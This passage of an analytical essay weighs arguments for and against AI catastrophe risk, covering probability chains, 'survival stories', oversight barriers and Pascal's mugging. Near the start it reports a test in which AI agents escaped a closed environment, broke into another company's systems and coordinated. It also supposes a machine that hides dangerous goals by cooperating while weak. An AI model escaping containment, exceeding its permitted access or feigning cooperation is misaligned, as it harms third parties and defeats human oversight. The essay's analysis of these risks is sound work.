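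But the relevant difference is how widely a system pursues a result, and people can test this by observing what it does, without finding out whether it is conscious. The agents that companies now sell already pursue results more widely than Stockfish does.

### How agents have behaved in tests

AI agents in tests have sometimes used harmful and forbidden means to pursue their assigned tasks. In one incident, a company was testing its models' hacking abilities when its agents got into the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Mounk writes that the agents escaped from a closed environment to search the internet for solutions and coordinated with one another.

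Kaplan blames the people who ran the test. They had turned off the models' safety controls, which he considers reasonable in a test and compares to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens. A single program then started about a thousand copies of itself, each with its own problem to solve. The copies should not have been able to communicate, and Kaplan thinks the test environment failed through incompetence and negligence. He accepts that AI products can do a lot of damage and need proper controls, but he compares extinction through AI to an alien landing and thinks people fear it mainly because of science fiction.

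Bad test design explains how the agents could get out, but not why they did. If Mounk's description is right, they got out because outside information would help them solve their assigned problems. That is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it doesn't require the agents to have goals of their own. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine could also have only the goal that somebody gave it. So even if Kaplan is right that AI has no goals of its own, that doesn't refute Bostrom's argument.

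The incident is much weaker evidence for a catastrophe. It suggests that agents will sometimes put success at a task above the rules, at least with their safety controls off. It doesn't show that they have lasting goals beyond the task, that they care about surviving after it, or that they would disempower humanity to succeed. In Thorstad's terms, it is evidence for goal pursuit but not for catastrophic goal pursuit. But it does count against relying on careful design alone, since the company failed to contain its own test.

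Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. If Bostrom is right, a machine with dangerous goals might cooperate for as long as it was too weak to gain from doing otherwise, so its good conduct in today's tests would be little evidence of what it would do with a real chance to take over. This makes Bostrom's theory hard to refute by observation, which is a fair reason to distrust confident predictions based on it, but not to think it false.

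An essay in Persuasion rejects the idea that AI systems will spontaneously develop their own goals and decide that humanity is a nuisance. It argues that the usual argument sounds much more plausible when "save humanity" replaces "destroy humanity", since AI could help to develop vaccines or prevent an asteroid strike. But a machine that can design a vaccine against any virus may also be able to design a virus, so its usefulness doesn't show that it would be safe.

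People could also lose control to machines that never seek it. Competition could, for example, lead trading firms to stop requiring human approval. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that gives only its author's own views, applies similar reasoning to a whole economy in which AI systems do almost everything better than people. Someone who rejects the argument that a superintelligence would seek power still needs a separate answer to this argument about competition.

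None of these objections to the claim that a superintelligence would seek power depends on when it arrives. Whether it arrives in 2027 or much later, the timing won't by itself show whether Kaplan was right about the danger.

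## When a possible event may reasonably be dismissed

Everyone ignores some possibilities that they can't rule out. Jerry Kaplan ignores the possibility that aliens will land tomorrow, and he thinks superintelligence scenarios deserve the same treatment. Whether they do depends on how probable they are, how bad the outcome would be and whether anyone can do something about it.

### Three meanings of "reject"

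Rejecting a scenario can mean giving it a low probability, declining to estimate its probability, or declining to act on it, and none of these implies another.

Whether people should prepare for an event doesn't depend only on how likely it is. Homeowners insure against fire even though the chance of a fire in any one year is well below 1%. The Sun will almost certainly make the Earth uninhabitable in a billion years or so, but nobody is preparing for it because there is nothing useful to do yet.

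Some people decline to give a probability at all. Economists distinguish risk, where people know the odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they don't. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that catastrophe through AI is so uncertain that we probably can't justify any number or even a range. That doesn't make catastrophe unlikely, because someone who doesn't know the odds can't say they are low. It doesn't justify inaction either, since people can take precautions without knowing the odds, as a traveller does by boiling local water that may be unsafe.

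### Multiplying along a chain

Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, doubts doomsday scenarios because they involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", any of which could fail. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes this as a typical view among professional sceptics.

Someone who grants that machine intelligence is possible must still accept five claims before predicting a catastrophe, from humans building human-level AI to machines gaining power over humanity. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 3%. So a person can think each claim is as likely as not and still consider the catastrophe improbable.

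This calculation is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true. Suppose a person gives each of the five claims a 50% chance when considering it separately, but would be much more confident of each later claim if the ones before it were true. If the first claim has a 50% chance and each later claim has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 33%, not 3%. Such connections are plausible, since whatever allowed engineers to build human-level AI soon might also help them go beyond it quickly.

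The chain also gives the probability of only one scenario. Someone who wants to know whether AI will ever cause a catastrophe doesn't need to multiply by the probabilities that human-level AI will come soon and that machines will surpass people quickly. Without those claims, three links remain. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all three is 51%, and if each has a 50% chance, it is 12.5%. The remaining links might be less likely if AI arrives later or improves more slowly, because people would have more time to prepare.

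The probability of an outcome must include every route to it. Luuk sets out six conditions for a fast catastrophe and finds three ways a superintelligence might try to meet them. It might gain access to dangerous equipment that already exists, work entirely through computers, or invent a new physical technology. Slow experiments would block only the last. People could also cause a catastrophe by using AI as a weapon. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) mentions a system for designing medicines that could easily be repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. If three routes have chances of 3%, 2% and 4%, and no two can happen together, the total chance is 9%.

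In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), a later survey with the same main title, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer Shermer by pointing out that AI is already harmful and would be disastrous in the wrong hands. This shows that AI can do some harm without the whole chain of events occurring, but not that human extinction is likely, because most harms are far smaller.

### What would have to go right

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four barriers, at least one of which has to hold:

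- Scientific difficulties prevent AI from ever becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau).
- People ban the research that would make it extremely powerful (a cultural plateau).
- AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity (alignment).
- Some powerful AI systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them (oversight).

Cappelen and colleagues find a weakness in every barrier. Companies are spending a lot of money and talent on overcoming the scientific difficulties, and a ban would need the agreement of countries racing one another. Powerful machines might compete with people for resources. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly, because small risks accumulate over the few thousand years they consider. With a constant 0.1% chance of disaster each year, the chance of at least one in a thousand years is 63%.

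The chance of destruction is the product of the probabilities that each barrier fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If every barrier has a 50% chance of holding, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If the four barriers have chances of holding of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, in the order above, the result is 21.6%. "Destruction" here includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

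Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. If there is at most an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus holds, a person must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work to estimate the risk at 5% or less.

The mathematics is the same as for the chain, since each link holds when the corresponding barrier fails. A person who gives each of four links an 80% chance should give each barrier a 20% chance of holding, and will get a 41% chance of catastrophe either way. But people aren't always so consistent, and they may doubt whatever claim they are asked to consider. The table shows how the chance of catastrophe changes if someone gives the same probability to four statements, depending on whether they describe steps towards catastrophe or barriers against it.

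| Probability given to each statement | Chance of catastrophe if the statements are steps | Chance of catastrophe if they are barriers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 66% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 80% | 41% | 0.16% |
| 90% | 66% | 0.01% |

Someone who gives every speculative statement about the future a 10% chance will think catastrophe unlikely when asked whether it will happen, and likely when asked whether it will be avoided, even though the evidence is the same. General scepticism about predictions is therefore not a reason to think that catastrophe is unlikely. The sceptic needs a reason to believe that a particular step towards catastrophe will fail or that a particular barrier will prevent it.

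### Whether the numbers mean anything

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the list of barriers may be incomplete. For instance, many powerful AI systems with bad goals might stop one another from taking over. The survival method overestimates the danger if people overlook ways of surviving, while the traditional chain underestimates it if they overlook routes to catastrophe. Dung recommends using both, with the chain as a lower bound and the survival stories as an upper bound. If the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one estimate is wrong.

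In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons the friend might not come, such as illness, a better party or trouble with a babysitter, and it would be odd if the actual reason wasn't on the list. The comparison is too favourable to their method, because people can list those reasons from long experience of friends missing parties, and nobody has comparable experience of civilisations encountering superintelligence.

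Grossi makes this difficulty more precise by showing that the estimated risk depends on how finely we divide up what we don't know. Suppose we add a fifth barrier, "something nobody has thought of", and give it a 50% chance because we know nothing about it. The risk falls from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If we then learn that "something" covers four separate possibilities, and give each of those 50%, the risk falls to about 0.4%.

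Grossi also shows how the estimate could be too low. If half of the ways of overseeing AI depend on other AI systems being aligned, that half will be useless once alignment has failed. The chance that oversight works then falls from 50% to 25%, and the risk rises from 6.25% to 9.375%. Cappelen and colleagues' formula already allows for this, because it uses the chance that oversight works given that alignment has failed. But someone who enters 50% for lack of a better estimate will probably forget to make the adjustment.

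Both examples undermine treating 50% as a neutral starting point, but not an estimate that rests on evidence about a particular barrier, such as the record of international bans or of tests in which AI systems tried to avoid oversight. Svarc gives this kind of reason for optimism in *Defending Alignment*, pointing out that countries often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter one another because they have comparable power, and that people might be unable to deter a superintelligence.

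Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, doubts that a technical plateau would make people safe. A financial crisis can happen when many connected banks have gradually become fragile and something sets off a collapse, even if no single bank is powerful enough to wreck the economy. Ordinary AI could weaken governments, armies and markets in the same way. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI able to cause extinction over a long period would count as extremely powerful, so this would not be a technical plateau. This reply keeps their categories consistent, but it makes a plateau harder to reach and so raises the estimated risk.

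### Who has to prove what

Floridi complained in 2015 that people who fear superintelligence hide behind a true conditional: if superintelligence appeared, we would be in deep trouble. He agreed with this, but added that we would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. He answered people who say only that superintelligence could happen by pointing out that an unknown relative could have just died and left you $10 million, but you would be foolish to start spending it.

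Floridi is right that neither the conditional nor the bare possibility is a reason to worry. But his comparison with the Horsemen works only if superintelligence is about as unlikely as they are. His reason for thinking so was that nobody knew how to begin building true AI. That reason is much weaker now, and companies are trying to build superintelligence.

The average American turkey grew from 13 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds. *The Economist* joked that if the trend continued, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000. We can confidently dismiss giant turkeys because we know their legs would break under their own weight long before they ran out of food. Sceptics about superintelligence have proposed limits too, such as a shortage of chips or slow experiments, but nobody has shown that these would stop machines near the human level.

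Thorstad asks for strong evidence before accepting an intelligence explosion, while Cappelen and colleagues want sceptics to explain how humanity will survive. Dung thinks both sides need arguments, since neither view is true by default. This seems right, and more confident claims should require more evidence. A person who says superintelligence will kill everyone by 2030 needs a great deal of evidence, and so does one who puts the chance of any such catastrophe this century at one in a million. A person who says the chance is between 1% and 20% makes a much weaker claim and needs less evidence, though still some.

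### Distant dangers

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article titled "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had asked fellows of the AAAI when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 people replied, or 41% of those asked. None said it would arrive in the next ten years, 7.5% said in ten to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

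Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the survey hadn't asked about threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was worried. They noted that the headline could equally have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They added that Etzioni's reasoning would imply that people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

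On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Eminent experts can be badly wrong about what is coming, but we can't judge from this story how often that happens, since few people remember the experts who correctly dismissed something.

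The comparison with climate change is better, because it shows that distance alone doesn't justify waiting. Whether it's reasonable to wait depends on how long preparation takes and whether people can do it later. If superintelligence is 30 years away and making it safe takes 40, people are already late. If making it safe takes only five years, and the work will be much easier once people know what the machines are like, they can wait.

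The computer scientist Michael Littman took the second view. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote his remark that working on specific safety mechanisms for general AI was like trying to engineer airbags before anyone had thought of cars. This was a serious objection in 2015. By 2026 researchers could test safety methods on existing AI agents that plan, write software and sometimes break the rules, though some of what they learn may not apply to a superintelligence.

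### Arguments for leaving the problem alone

Swoboda and colleagues examine three arguments critics often make in the media. Each is mainly about what to do, and could be sound even if catastrophe were fairly likely.

One argument for dismissing superintelligence scenarios starts from the claim that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or malicious. We already have good reasons to guard against these failings, the argument goes, so we don't need to spend much on studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. They also warn that if every bad decision about technology counts as a human failing, the claim becomes true but useless, because an engineer who wants to make a machine safe needs to know more than that people make mistakes.

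Another argument is that people will have many opportunities to stop. Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, so it would want to preserve humanity until machines could run the whole economy. Eric Schmidt once asked whether people wouldn't notice a computer trying to exterminate them and then shut it down.

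Swoboda and colleagues find the opportunities before anyone builds a superintelligence more promising than the later ones, since a machine that far exceeds people at planning and persuasion might get what it needs without their consent, for example by making money on financial markets or manipulating public opinion. Even the early opportunities help only if people take them. Pinker's advice is good, but it is a reason to restrain the companies that are trying to build such a machine rather than to stop worrying about it.

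The most common of the three arguments is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is causing now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Floridi called fear of superintelligence "irresponsibly distracting" and a preoccupation of rich societies that forget famine and poverty. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

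*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. They were much more concerned about the present harms, and according to the University of Zurich, their awareness of these harms persisted even after apocalyptic warnings. The experiments are good evidence of how ordinary readers react to headlines, but weaker evidence about legislators and research funders, who have limited time and money and may have to choose between addressing present harms and preventing a catastrophe.

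Swoboda and colleagues find little sign of a trade-off in politics either. They cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, but readers can check the example themselves. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs. For instance, cleaning biased material out of training data might do nothing to prevent a takeover.

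Even if discussing superintelligence distracts from AI's present harms, that does not make catastrophe less likely. Someone who gives superintelligence a 10% chance of killing everyone has no reason to lower that estimate on learning that AI is also spreading misinformation.

### Small chances and large stakes

A small probability can matter a great deal when the possible loss is large enough. If there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 80 million. This figure is an average over a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does. A policy that reduced the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save eight million lives on average.

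The usual objection is that this way of reasoning can justify anything. Imagine that a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magical powers to kill 10³⁰ people in another universe if you refuse. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in 10²⁰. The expected number of deaths is still ten billion, more than the world's population, so it seems you should pay. If you lower the probability, he can threaten more people. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and most agree that you should keep your money, though they disagree about why.

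A 1% chance of extinction is higher than many of the risks that people insure against, and it amounts to 80 million expected deaths even if we count only people who are already alive. With a chance of one in a trillion, the same calculation gives 0.008 expected deaths, and few people would think that worth much effort. The number becomes large again only if we include future generations. If extinction would prevent the lives of 10¹⁶ future people, a one-in-a-trillion chance gives an expected loss of ten thousand lives. People who distrust calculations of this last kind can reject them and still take a 1% chance seriously.

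One rule is to ignore every probability below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, which he estimated was the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. But whether a risk falls below a fixed threshold can depend on how people group their choices. If each of 100 new AI models has a one-in-20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, every release falls below Buffon's threshold, but the hundred together carry a risk of about 0.5%, fifty times the threshold.

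Vredenburgh finds the same problem in the precautionary principle, which roughly forbids choices that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Each new model may add too little risk to be forbidden, and the threshold is so vague that one more model never seems to cross it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that decision-makers should also count how each step makes later steps harder to avoid, and that the risk must cross the threshold at some point, even if nobody can say exactly when. This is correct in theory, but it won't help a government decide about a particular model.

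It is more useful to ask where the probability comes from and whether it could change. No evidence supports the stranger's threat, and an equally baseless story in which paying causes the deaths would cancel it out. By contrast, people can investigate how quickly AI is improving, whether it breaks rules in tests and whether safety methods work, and revise their estimates up or down. Kaplan's alien landing is closer to the stranger's threat in this respect, since nothing anyone has observed makes a landing more likely tomorrow than on any other day.

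Whether a small risk justifies action also depends on what the action would sacrifice. A 1% risk of extinction, or 80 million expected deaths, would easily justify independent safety tests, which cost comparatively little. It doesn't so easily justify stopping AI research, because delay could also lead to many deaths. More than 60 million people die each year, and if superintelligence would cure ageing and most diseases, as Bostrom supposes in his calculation about when to launch it, a year's delay could mean tens of millions of deaths that could have been prevented. Someone who multiplies a small chance of extinction by eight billion people also has to multiply the chance of those cures by the number of people they would save.
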